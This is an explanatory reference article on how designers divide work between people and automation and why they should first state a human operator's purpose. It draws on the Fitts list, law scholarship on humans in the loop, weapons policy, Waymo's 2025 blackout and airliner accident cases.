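# Stating the purpose of the human operator before dividing work with automation

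## How is work usually divided between people and machines?

Function allocation is the design decision about which parts of a system's work go to people, which to machines and which to both. Designers of aircraft, power stations, factories and cars all make this decision. Human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment to the people who use it, studies how best to make it. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes a sequence in which a design team starts with the system's goals, identifies the functions they require, and only then decides who or what will perform each one.

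A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, whether a person or a machine does it. An airliner's functions in flight include holding course, turning onto a new heading, watching the engines, and choosing a diversion airport, where the plane lands if the planned destination closes or a passenger falls seriously ill. Either a pilot or an autopilot can hold the course, so designers have to decide which one will.

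A role is the position a human holds in the system, such as monitor, decision maker or backup, with the responsibility and control that go with it. A purpose is the reason a human is in the system, stated so that someone can check whether the design serves it. The two are easy to confuse. "The pilot monitors the autopilot" describes a role but doesn't explain why the airline wants a person monitoring it. A clear explanation might show that the pilot should do something else.

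### The Fitts list

The best-known method of allocation goes back to a report on air traffic control. Ten psychologists wrote it for the Air Navigation Development Board, the US body then planning new traffic-control equipment, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. In shortened form, their answer was this:

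| People had the edge in | Machines of 1951 had the edge in |
|---|---|
| noticing very faint lights and sounds | reacting fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| recognising patterns of light or sound | repeating routine tasks |
| improvising and varying a procedure | holding information briefly, then wiping it |
| storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | deductive reasoning, calculation included |
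| inductive reasoning, from cases to a rule | doing many things at once |
| judgment | |

In comparison allocation, also known as the Fitts list approach, the designer uses such a list to assign each function to whichever performs it better, a person or a machine.

On the airliner, the machine holds course because the work is routine and continuous. It also handles turns because it reacts faster than a pilot. Fitts and colleagues cite flight tests in which experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The pilot chooses a diversion airport because that requires judgment and recalling the right facts at the right time.

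A designer cannot tell from the list alone whether a person or a machine should watch the engines. Listening for an engine that runs rough involves detecting faint sounds and recognising patterns, which are human strengths on the list. But watching a healthy engine for hours is routine work, which is a machine strength. Fitts and colleagues answered the question elsewhere in the same chapter, where they judged people to be poor monitors and proposed that, as a rule, machines should monitor people.

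They were also less sure of the list than many of its later users. They wrote of "present-day machines", warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build, and admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. Their first recommendation was research into the relative abilities of people and machines, because designers had few rules to go by. They also set conditions that did not depend on whether a person or a machine was better at a task. They argued that a person's tasks should keep that person active and be interesting in themselves, since alertness and efficiency depend on this.

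### Leftovers and costs

Inagaki describes two alternatives to comparison, both taken from Rouse's 1991 classification of the traditional methods. In one of them, leftover allocation, designers automate everything they can and leave people the rest. For example, an autopilot holds course and makes the turns, sensors monitor the engines, and the pilot chooses the diversion airport for as long as no software can. Comparison may well give the pilot the same role. Leftover allocation differs from comparison when a machine can do a job but does it worse than a person, because designers automate the job anyway.

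The other method is allocation by cost. Even where the technology exists, the designer gives a function to a person if automating it would cost more than hiring someone. For watching the engines, the comparison depends on how many crew members the airline already needs. If it must pay two pilots anyway, having one of them watch the gauges adds nothing to the payroll, so the benefits of an automatic monitor must justify its price. If the job would require a third crew member, the monitor looks cheap compared with another salary.

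Cost calculations like these are easy to get wrong. Fitts and colleagues deliberately left economics out of their analysis, but they still gave an example of an unexpected cost. Assistants in traffic-control centres had been learning the controller's job by watching it. The centres then installed new flight-tracking boards, arranged so that assistants could no longer see what the controller was doing. Fitts and colleagues thought the authorities might soon have to open special schools to train controllers.

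Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, objects that the leftover and cost methods treat operators like machine parts and may force them to adapt to the equipment against their will. The comparison method at least takes some account of what people are like. But a pilot who is better than a machine at some function when fresh may be worse at it after a long night or under time pressure, and a designer who makes the comparison only once will miss this change.

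A fixed division of work does not suit the way pilots use existing automation. Flying involves lateral navigation (holding course and turning) and vertical navigation (climbing and descending). By Inagaki's account, pilots usually handle both during takeoff, often hand both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A designer who had to fix the division permanently could automate neither function, only lateral navigation, only vertical navigation, or both, but none of these options is practical. Many researchers have therefore turned to dynamic allocation, in which functions pass between person and machine as conditions change.

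A person and a machine can also share a function. Levels of automation are grades between fully manual and fully automatic work, and the standard scale, which Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978, has ten. In choosing a diversion airport, for example, at level 2 the computer lists all the options, at level 4 it suggests one, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the pilot approves, and at level 6 it gives the pilot a limited time to veto the suggestion. At level 10 it acts and ignores the pilot. The scale is useful for describing automation but has worked less well as an operating rule. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point to several airlines that based their policies on fixed levels and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off in combinations that don't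 fit an ordered scale.

### Two objections to comparing

In 1963, Jordan attacked the very idea of comparing people with machines. To compare a pilot with an autopilot, a designer must describe both in the same terms, and in practice these are machine terms such as speed, force and error rate. Once the designer has described a person's work that exactly, an engineer can in principle build a device that does it better. On this reasoning, a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable, so a designer who carries the comparison through to the end removes people from the system. Jordan thought designers should instead treat people and machines as complementary. A good system relies on people for flexibility and machines for consistency, so that each makes up for what the other lacks.

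Machine learning has weakened part of this argument. Systems now perform tasks that nobody managed to describe exactly, so it is no longer safe to assume that tasks which resist description will stay with people. The same progress makes the warning about where comparison leads look stronger, because the list of tasks that machines do better keeps growing. Complementarity, however, does not tell designers how to assign a particular task. A designer who accepts that pilot and automation should cover for each other still does not know which of them should watch the engines. Sheridan's compromise, as Inagaki reports it, is to stop comparing people and machines but keep the facts about what each does best.

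In 1985, Price made the more practical objection that allocation methods need large amounts of data on human performance, specific to the conditions of a new design. For the engines, a designer would need to know how reliably a pilot in the ninth hour of a night flight notices a slow fall in oil pressure on a particular display while managing a particular workload. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," Price wrote, in a passage that Jamieson and Skraaning quote.

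Jamieson and Skraaning think the prediction has held, based on evidence about levels of automation. They reviewed a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects performance and found that only four had used anyone other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators to these four. Across the five, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance on the main task was zero in three, strongly negative in one and perfectly positive in one. Five studies are too few to show that no pattern exists, but they do show that designers of real cockpits and control rooms have little evidence to guide them.

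If Price is right, the method would work given data that nobody is likely to collect. Jordan, by contrast, held that "faulty concepts" had led the field to a dead end and that more facts would not help. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Jordan.

### Why the list has lasted

Despite this, the Fitts list is still used, for decent reasons. It fits on half a page, contains no equations and applies to almost any system. More elaborate methods, which account for workload, timing or differences between individuals, tend to need heavy calculation and cover only narrow cases. The list also describes fairly well how engineers have mostly divided the work, with machines collecting the data and running the control loops while people diagnose, plan and decide. This supports the list as a theory of engineers' habits, but it doesn't show that those habits are good.

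Recent reviews find its influence nearly everywhere. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published the initial findings of a systematic review in June 2025 as *Function Allocation* (2025). In December, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed with a long review of the same subject, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They screened 8,729 titles published since 1983, when the Commission issued the research behind its present guidance, and kept 123. About 39 per cent of these set out qualitative methods, which describe possible divisions of work without measuring anything. About 24 per cent were quantitative and 27 per cent mixed. Newer methods were no more likely to be quantitative than older ones.

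Few of the 123 papers mention the Fitts list by name. But nearly all of those that discuss how to keep people involved would leave decisions to the human and routine work to the machine, and the great majority favour a moderate level of automation, with the person approving each action or having a short time to veto it. Dickerson and colleagues attribute this agreement to machines' lack of judgment and expertise, although they note that AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. Their percentages are somewhat uncertain because the team discarded any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, a rule most likely to exclude the field's central terms, and relied on reference lists to find papers it had missed.

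They are more hopeful than Price about data, because cheap, simplified control-room simulators would let many non-experts try out different allocations. But the simulators they describe concentrate on tasks that rely on practised skill or following rules, and choosing a diversion airport in bad weather is not obviously one of those.

### The question that goes unasked

These methods never require a designer to say what the human is for, even at the start. According to *Function Allocation*, the process begins by asking whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, the designer has to divide the work between people and machines.

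Suppose an inspector asks three design teams why there is a pilot aboard. The team that divided the work by comparing people with machines replies that people still choose diversion airports better than software does. The team that gave the pilot whatever could not be automated says that no software can make that choice yet, and the team that divided the work by cost says that the software would be too expensive. Each answer depends on what machines can do or what they cost in a particular year, so it stops being valid when those facts change, and none gives the inspector a standard for checking the cockpit.

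Dynamic allocation repeatedly compares the person with the machine as they work, but it still leaves the operator's purpose undefined. Dickerson and colleagues describe a method for an assembly line in which a robot takes over more tasks when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and hands them back when the partner recovers.

The gap matters because functions depend on one another. To choose a diversion airport well, a pilot needs to know where the aircraft is heading and how its engines are behaving. A pilot who has not been steering or monitoring the engines may lack that knowledge when the choice arises. Lisanne Bainbridge made this problem famous in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Fitts and colleagues had anticipated it, and they came close to stating a purpose for the operator when they wrote that human flexibility is insurance against complete breakdown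 in an emergency. But they included flexibility only as an item in a list of abilities. A designer who works from the list will use it to decide which functions to give the pilot, and will not be prompted to ask what else the pilot must do throughout the flight to be able to respond flexibly in an emergency.

In purpose-based allocation, designers first decide why a human is needed and then give the human the functions that purpose requires, even those a machine performs better. For example, if the purpose calls for a pilot who knows at every moment where the aircraft is going, the pilot may make the turns, even if an autopilot makes them more smoothly. Paul Schutte, a NASA researcher, developed this approach for airline cockpits and presents it in *How to make the most of your human* (2017). He calls it role-based.

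## What purposes can a human serve in an automated system?

Schutte sees the airline pilot as an exception handler, whose purpose is to avoid or deal with complex, unforeseen and dangerous situations. Other systems need people for other reasons, even though those people could use similar screens and buttons. A benefits office may want a caseworker to catch wrong decisions. A court may keep a judge because a defendant deserves a human one, and a company may want an employee to take the blame.

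A person's position in a system does not reliably show why the person is there. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions. A human is a gate if the system cannot produce a decision without them, and a switch if the system decides by default but the human can change or stop the result. On the ten-level scale of automation, the person changes from a gate to a switch between levels 5 and 6, where a veto replaces approval. One person can hold both positions, as the owner of a self-driving car may be a gate for the destination, which the car cannot set for itself, and a switch for the driving.

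A designer can make a human a gate or a switch without that role serving any purpose. For example, a clerk who must click "approve" before each decision takes effect is a gate, but doesn't oversee anything if they click without reading. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux point out that, as the law is worded, a click like this could be enough to comply.

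### Nine reasons for having a human

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a paper by three US law professors, has the fullest list of purposes. It gives nine reasons why policymakers might want a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in a decision that an algorithm would otherwise make alone. The professors call these reasons "roles", but each is a purpose because it explains why the person is there. They offer the list as illustrative and note that one person often serves several purposes at once.

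The most straightforward purpose is correction, which may mean catching plain errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, charged people with fraud if they did not answer, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The figures are only weak evidence that human review would solve the problem, because reviewers were still often wrong and part of the gap may reflect which cases reached them.

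An output can also be right on average but wrong for a particular case. A program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood is available for transfusion. A doctor should adjust the estimate for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or for a clinic that has no blood. But every case is unusual in some way, and a reviewer who adjusts all of them gives up the consistency that was one reason for using software.

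A human may also correct for the system's bias. Facial recognition systems have made more mistakes with Black women than with white men, and lawmakers in the EU and Colorado require a person to verify matches, perhaps for this reason. This helps only if the person is less biased than the software, which will vary by field.

Resilience is a system's ability to withstand failure with limited harm. A pilot serves this purpose by taking over when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive, and a plant operator does so by shutting down a process that is out of control. Correction and resilience both improve results, but they make different demands on people. A fraud reviewer handles a steady flow of cases, while a pilot may go years without needing to take over from a failing autopilot.

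Some purposes concern what a system's operators owe to the people it affects, and one of these is to justify decisions. Someone who loses a job or goes to prison usually wants to know why, and many algorithms cannot produce a satisfying reason. A human can give one, and French administrative law requires officials to be able to explain the basis of an algorithm's recommendation. In a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, people considered decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the origin of the data mattered far more. The risk is that an official invents a reason afterwards that has nothing to do with how the software reached its result, and that this still makes the decision look more legitimate.

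A human can also serve to protect people's dignity, though this purpose is harder to define. In the strong version of the argument, letting a machine make an important decision about people treats them as bundles of data, however good the decision, so only a human decision-maker shows them proper respect. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects this view and calls it "neo-Luddite". A court that accepted it might keep a judge in charge of sentencing even if software predicted reoffending more accurately. France bans automated decisions in its courts.

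In a weaker version of the dignity argument, the human matters because a person can listen, adapt the decision or answer for it. Dignity then adds nothing to correction, justification and accountability, which a designer could provide for directly, so it is a separate purpose only in the strong version.

Accountability means that someone answers for the outcome. Some medical software makes recommendations but leaves the final decision, and the moral and legal responsibility for it, to the physician. Crootof and colleagues accept this arrangement if the physician has the power, information, judgment and time to decide. A person who lacks these may become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for events beyond their control.

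The remaining purposes have little to do with the quality of individual decisions. One is friction, which means using human slowness to hold back a fast system. Some websites use friction to stop automated fraud by making visitors pick out certain pictures before a purchase, and regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade.

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. The official report attributed the crash to an algorithm that completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally take several hours, though others dispute this account. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that automatically halt trading when prices fall too quickly.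 If a human's only purpose in a system is to slow it down, a timer may therefore be enough.

Some automated systems keep a human in place to preserve that person's job. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" purpose, because the person only has to be there. They find it predictable that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and stresses that AI should assist people. Preserving jobs can be a respectable aim, but it puts workers ahead of the people the system affects. Keeping truckers at the wheel, for example, might mean more accidents. Those who want to protect jobs also tend to say the human is there to correct errors, which hides the obvious alternative of demanding better software.

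A human stand-in shows that someone has acted on the risks of automation, whether or not the action works. One example is a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who can answer complaints only with "that's all the computer will let me do." Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

Finally, a person can be an interface, like a tax adviser who enters a client's details into a program and explains the result in plain words. Employers sometimes use people for this because they cost less than a well-designed screen. This is a borderline case because the adviser may have no part in the decision.

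### Judging whether the human helped

These purposes call for different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who justifies decisions needs to see how the software reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. A liability sponge only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess whether adding a human worked without knowing what the human was there to do.

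Michigan's reviewers did badly at correcting errors, since 44 of every 100 accusations they reviewed were false. If the state had wanted them to explain accusations, the test would be whether claimants understood the reasons well enough to contest them. If it had wanted them only to slow the accusations down, they could have succeeded without catching any errors.

An evaluator can run the system with and without the human and compare errors, costs, delays and complaints. This comparison is useful, but if the human reduces errors and lengthens delays, someone has to know the human's purpose to decide whether the result counts as success.

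Crootof and colleagues want legislators to state the human operator's purpose, or at least to make designers state it. They expect some reluctance, because few companies will admit that an employee is there to take the blame. They suggest regulators could offer lighter scrutiny to designers who explain the purpose well and impose fines on those who refuse.

### Three purposes for weapon operators

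Scharre has a shorter list of three roles, based on what weapon operators do today. Without an essential operator, the weapon cannot hit its target accurately and effectively. A moral agent judges whether the use of force is appropriate. A fail-safe steps in if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

An American F-15E crew served all three purposes on 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo. The crew had launched a weapon at a suspected radar site in Serbia, and the weapons officer was steering it remotely, using the picture from an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, the officer decided to steer the weapon into an empty field. With a satellite-guided bomb, the crew would not have been essential operators after launch, but they could still have acted as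 moral agents and fail-safes if they were able to see the target and cancel the strike.

The essential operator does not really belong on a list of purposes, because "essential" means that the machine cannot yet do the work alone. That is the same reason humans are given work under leftover allocation. Scharre expects automation to make many essential operators unnecessary, but thinks the moral agent and the fail-safe may be far harder to replace. Both have counterparts among the nine reasons. The fail-safe provides resilience and some correction, while the moral agent combines accountability with fitting a decision to the situation.

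Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) derive a list of purposes, which does not include the essential operator, from three objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that such weapons could not comply with the laws of war, so a human must be a fail-safe who prevents unlawful attacks. The second is that nobody would be accountable for what the weapons did, so a human must be someone others can hold to account. The third is that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, so a human must be the moral agent who makes the decision. The same method would work for a benefits office or a hospital, where a designer could begin by asking what would be wrong with a system that had no human operator.

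Someone other than the operator can serve the purpose. In a monograph on US weapons policy, Deveraux (2026) argues that the policy should define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Commanders at different levels would then know when and how they may use the weapon.

### Designing the role

A designer who knows the purpose still has to work out a role that serves it. Knee and Schryver (1989), in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, held that engineers must design operators' roles just as they design other critical parts of a system. The two researchers worked on control systems for advanced nuclear reactors at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They expected intelligent machines to take on responsibility as well as control, and warned that roles would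 otherwise develop in an ad hoc way. Their paper uses a grid that Schryver had published the year before:

| | No control | Joint control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full responsibility** | Supervisor or monitor | Senior partner | Sole participant |
| **Joint responsibility** | Hands-off partner | Equal partner | Hands-on partner |
| **No responsibility** | Consultant, accessory or observer | Junior partner | Assistant |

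Control here means operating the process directly. When a human and a machine divide all the responsibility and control between them, the human's role determines the machine's. If the human is the supervisor, the machine is the assistant, and if the human is the sole participant, the machine is a consultant that only gives advice.

The supervisor is responsible for everything but acts only through the machine. Knee and Schryver thought that supervisors may feel removed from the process and become passive monitors. With no direct control, they have little to do, so it is hard to stay alert. They also find it harder to maintain a mental model, their picture of what the plant is doing and why, because automating the manual work can remove the cues they used to keep it up to date.

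As evidence, Knee and Schryver cite a 1987 study by Roth, Bennett and Woods, in which technicians diagnosed faults in electromechanical equipment using an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. When the technicians only supplied information or followed instructions, technician and program together performed worse. Yet the program depended on them to handle problems its designers had not anticipated. The technicians were not supervisors in the grid's sense, so the study supports the general point about passive roles better than the specific claim about supervisors.

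The paper's remedy is to give the supervisor meaningful involvement in running the system, or to share responsibility. A hands-off partner must agree on a plan with the machine before it acts, and so has a reason to stay engaged. But if the machine explains its intentions poorly, the pair may revert to supervisor and assistant. Knee and Schryver thought equal partnership might be the most stable arrangement, though they offered no experiment comparing the nine roles.

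The grid describes a role but not its purpose. For example, the driver of an automated truck is a supervisor if they are responsible for the journey while the software drives. Crootof and colleagues note that such a driver might be there to correct the software's errors, to preserve a job or to take the blame for a crash. Passivity is dangerous if the driver is there to correct errors, and the company should then spend money to prevent it, but a passive driver is fine if the purpose is to preserve a job. Knee and Schryver propose their cure on the assumption that the operator is there to help the system run safely and efficiently.

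### When purposes conflict

A person who serves two purposes may be unable to serve both at once. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced this problem in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks early on out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. They are a form of friction because the car waits for an answer before taking a risk.

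During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in jammed streets and made the congestion worse. Waymo later paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

An example with invented figures shows how fast this can happen. Suppose ten people each answer three requests a minute, so they can handle 30 a minute in total. At 25 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 30 cars every minute. After ten minutes it contains 300 cars, and the last of them will wait ten minutes for an answer.

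Friction requires a pause at each doubtful signal, while resilience in a blackout requires cars to clear the junctions quickly, partly so that emergency vehicles can get through. The same staff cannot provide both once requests arrive faster than they can answer them. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, considers this an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software fault. If he is right, better driving software alone would not have solved the problem, because the company also needed a plan for its staff.

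Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. In effect, it put resilience ahead of friction during outages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) likewise recommends friction at strategic points for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Users who must approve one step after another can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention, and the friction then undermines correction as well.

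### What a purpose statement should contain

The statement "A human will remain in the loop" would not have helped Waymo's staff decide what to do in the blackout. A usable statement of purpose has five elements. The list is this reference's own synthesis, and the example is invented.

| Element | Example for the remote staff of a driverless taxi fleet |
|---|---|
| Which situations | Traffic lights fail across a district |
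| What outcome | No taxi blocks a junction or delays an emergency vehicle |
| How much time | Every car that asks for help gets an answer within 20 seconds |
| What authority | Staff may send cars through in groups, reroute them or order the whole fleet to park |
| How success is checked | Staff rehearse a failure of half the city's lights twice a year, and the company logs every wait over 20 seconds |

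The situations should be defined by scale as well as kind, because an arrangement that works when ten lights fail may stop working when a thousand do. The outcome has to be observable. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective human oversight "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". That is a sound aim, but a designer still has to specify which harms the operator should reduce.

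Whether a person can serve the purpose can depend on how much time they have. The F-15E crew had twelve seconds, which was enough to recognise a steeple and turn the weapon away. Operators facing a barrage of rockets may not have enough time. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can be set to fire without approval while a person watches and can intervene.

Authority must belong to particular people. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight does not arise incidentally and that organisations must appoint and train people to do it. A remote worker who sees a jam forming but has no authority to park the fleet can only answer the next request in the queue.

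The check should cover the situations in the statement, including those that have not happened yet. After the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that a robotaxi company could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). US railroad rules offer a model for the paperwork. They require companies to log hazards and record their assumptions about human performance, so that others can later test those assumptions against experience, as Crootof and colleagues explain.

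Dignity and justification are harder to check than waiting times. But an inspector can still find out whether an official heard the claimant's side before the decision took effect, and whether the official's reasons match how the software reached its result. If a design team cannot name any observation that would show the person in the system is failing, that person probably serves no real purpose.

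## Are people still needed for situations nobody foresaw?

Designers most often justify keeping a person in an automated system by saying that something may happen that nobody planned for. Schutte's exception handler is there for the same reason. This reasoning assumes that such situations will keep arising and that a person will deal with them better than a machine would. The first assumption is much easier to support than the second.

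### Why designs stay incomplete

Many systems that run mostly by computer still have human operators because, as Inagaki explains, designers cannot foresee every event in a system's lifetime. Operators therefore have to be on site to do what Rasmussen and Goodstein called, in 1985, "completing the system design".

The argument for keeping people is that automation follows rules its designers wrote for the events they expected, and sooner or later something happens that no rule covers, or that makes a sensible rule do harm. Someone then has to work out a response on the spot, finishing a job that the designers could not.

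A fault on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, shows how small a gap in a design can be. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the fault. Three units measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. When all three agreed, the flight computers averaged the first two readings. When one of those two jumped, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. The designers had allowed for a faulty unit and for a sudden spike, but not for a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first. One unit produced spikes with that spacing, and the computers twice pitched the nose down.

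The pilots quickly regained height each time. The captain worked out that his display was unreliable and used the first officer's instead. He also took manual control so he could react faster to another dive.

In 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which powered the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this failure but judged it so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it. The crew steered by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of power, with help from an off-duty United check pilot who happened to be aboard. They reached the airport at Sioux City, and most of the people on board survived the crash landing.

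When an engine failed on Qantas Flight 32, nearly 60 messages appeared on the cockpit displays, and the crew had too many procedures to deal with. One procedure would have moved fuel from the undamaged wing into the damaged one, which was leaking, so the crew ignored that procedure. They still needed 50 minutes to work through the relevant checklists, and they managed it only because there were five pilots in the cockpit.

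Sarter and colleagues analysed 14 accidents of this kind, which they chose because the crews had prevented the worst outcome. Cases chosen this way show that people can improvise in situations the design didn't cover, but not how often they succeed.

### Removing the pilot leaves everyone else's mistakes

Schutte uses the incomplete-design argument against flying without pilots. People also design, program, build, maintain and dispatch aircraft, and all of them make mistakes. Each person in this chain catches some earlier mistakes and adds a few new ones. An airline that removes the pilot eliminates the pilot's mistakes but also loses the last chance to catch everyone else's.

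In his view, the mistakes that remain may be the more dangerous ones. A pilot's mistake generally affects one or two aircraft and is noticed before the flight ends, while a programmer's mistake can go unnoticed for years in every aircraft of a type. The mistake behind the Qantas dives did so in the software of the A330 and A340. Programming mistakes also take longer to fix. Today, when someone finds a software or database error, pilots receive a notice and work around it on their next flight. Without pilots, the airline might have to ground the fleet, restrict where it flies or rush a correction past the usual tests.

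Schutte compares kinds of error but gives no rates. A fault that affects a whole fleet once in thirty years might still kill fewer people than the ordinary mistakes of thousands of pilots. Software is also easier to correct, because engineers can fix every copy once they understand a fault, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one.

### The case against relying on pilots

Boeing used to publish the primary causes of airliner accidents, and each year it attributed 55 to 80 per cent of them to the flight crew. Many people concluded that flying would be safer without pilots. Uber made this case for pilotless air taxis in 2016, naming pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and saying that operators would want "full autonomy as quickly as possible" (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*). The argument gets stronger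 with time, since machines keep improving while human reflexes and memory do not.

People also fail at the very task that is supposed to justify their presence. In February 2015, one engine of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 stopped producing thrust shortly after takeoff from Taipei because of a fault in an automatic system. The crew misdiagnosed the problem and shut down the other engine, which was working. Sarter and colleagues compare this flight with four others that lost both engines:

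| Flight | Cause | Height | How the crew coped | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | Water from a thunderstorm | 16,500 ft | Communicated well, stayed calm | 0 of 45 |
| Air Transat 236 | Fuel leak | 39,000 and 33,000 ft | Communicated well, stayed calm | 0 of 306 |
| SAS 751 | Ice | About 3,000 ft | Communicated well, stayed calm | 0 of 129 |
| Tuninter 1153 | Wrong fuel gauges hid an empty tank | 23,000 and 22,000 ft | Panicked; the controller struggled with English | 16 of 39 |
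| TransAsia 235 | One fault, then the crew's mistake | About 1,500 ft | Confused, acted without cross-checking | 43 of 58 |

Sarter and colleagues attribute much of the difference to communication and calm. Five flights are too few to separate the effects of these from those of altitude, weather and luck, and the captain of United 232 himself put luck first among the reasons his passengers survived. But crews in similar trouble perform very differently, and a designer who relies on the crew to handle exceptions cannot choose which crew will be flying. In 2009, for example, the crew of Air France Flight 447 stalled a flyable aircraft after its autopilot disconnected.

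A person who departs from the plan can also make things worse. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany, and their onboard devices coordinated to advise each crew how to avoid the other aircraft. One crew descended as advised. The other was advised to climb but also descended, and the aircraft collided.

Schutte questions whether accident statistics are good evidence for replacing pilots with automation. The pilot is the last person in the chain, so a mistake that everyone else has missed tends to look like the pilot's. Naming the crew as the primary cause does not show that automation would have saved the aircraft. In the Air France case, the automation had stopped flying the aircraft, as its designers intended. It is also unclear whether automation made flying safer. Schutte says the accident rate rose between 1980 and 1990, when airlines adopted the flight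 management computer. It fell in the following decade, when automation became normal, but airlines were also training crews to work better as teams.

These answers weaken the statistical evidence but don't reverse it. The point about automation that disengages is a fair criticism of the autopilots of 2015, but it wouldn't apply to a machine designed to keep flying in every condition.

### What accident counts leave out

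A larger problem is that Boeing's percentages describe only flights that ended in an accident. Holbrook and colleagues illustrate this with the work of the mathematician Abraham Wald, who advised the Allies on where to put armour on their bombers in the Second World War. Analysts had mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft and wanted to protect the places with the most holes. Wald recommended protecting the places with none, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident files have the opposite gap, since they include the flights on which the crew failed to correct a problem but omit those on which the crew succeeded.

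ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the main North American pilots' union, tries to fill this gap with an estimate. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) makes the same argument from base rates. Between 2007 and 2016, airlines completed about 629,000 safe jet flights for every accident. Observers have found that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, or about 126,000 flights per accident. If human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents, dividing 126,000 by 0.8 gives roughly 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error.

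ALPA concludes that pilots "cause safety every day", but the figure doesn't justify that conclusion because it counts every malfunction as a danger. Many malfunctions have a standard checklist, and some would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. If one malfunction in 1,000 would have ended in an accident without the crew, pilots prevent about 157 accidents for each one that human error helps to cause. If the proportion is one in a million, human error helps to cause more accidents than pilots prevent. The break-even point is one in 157,000, and nobody has measured the true proportion. It is probably well above that, since the malfunctions include failed engines, but the calculation also assumes that no machine would have responded in the crew's place.

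Holbrook and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by interviewing pilots and tower controllers and searching flight records. They found flights that were on track to be too fast at 1,000 feet until the crew reset the speed or slowed the descent. No reporting system collects such actions, and pilots rarely volunteer them because they consider them part of the job. An earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports found that only 12.4 per cent fully followed the published arrival route and altitudes. Some of the deviations were probably sensible responses to storms, but flight tracks alone don't show why they happened.

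This work supports the view that pilots add to safety in ways that accident files don't record. It provides less evidence about unforeseen events, because a gradual increase in speed on approach is a familiar problem that engineers could train software to correct.

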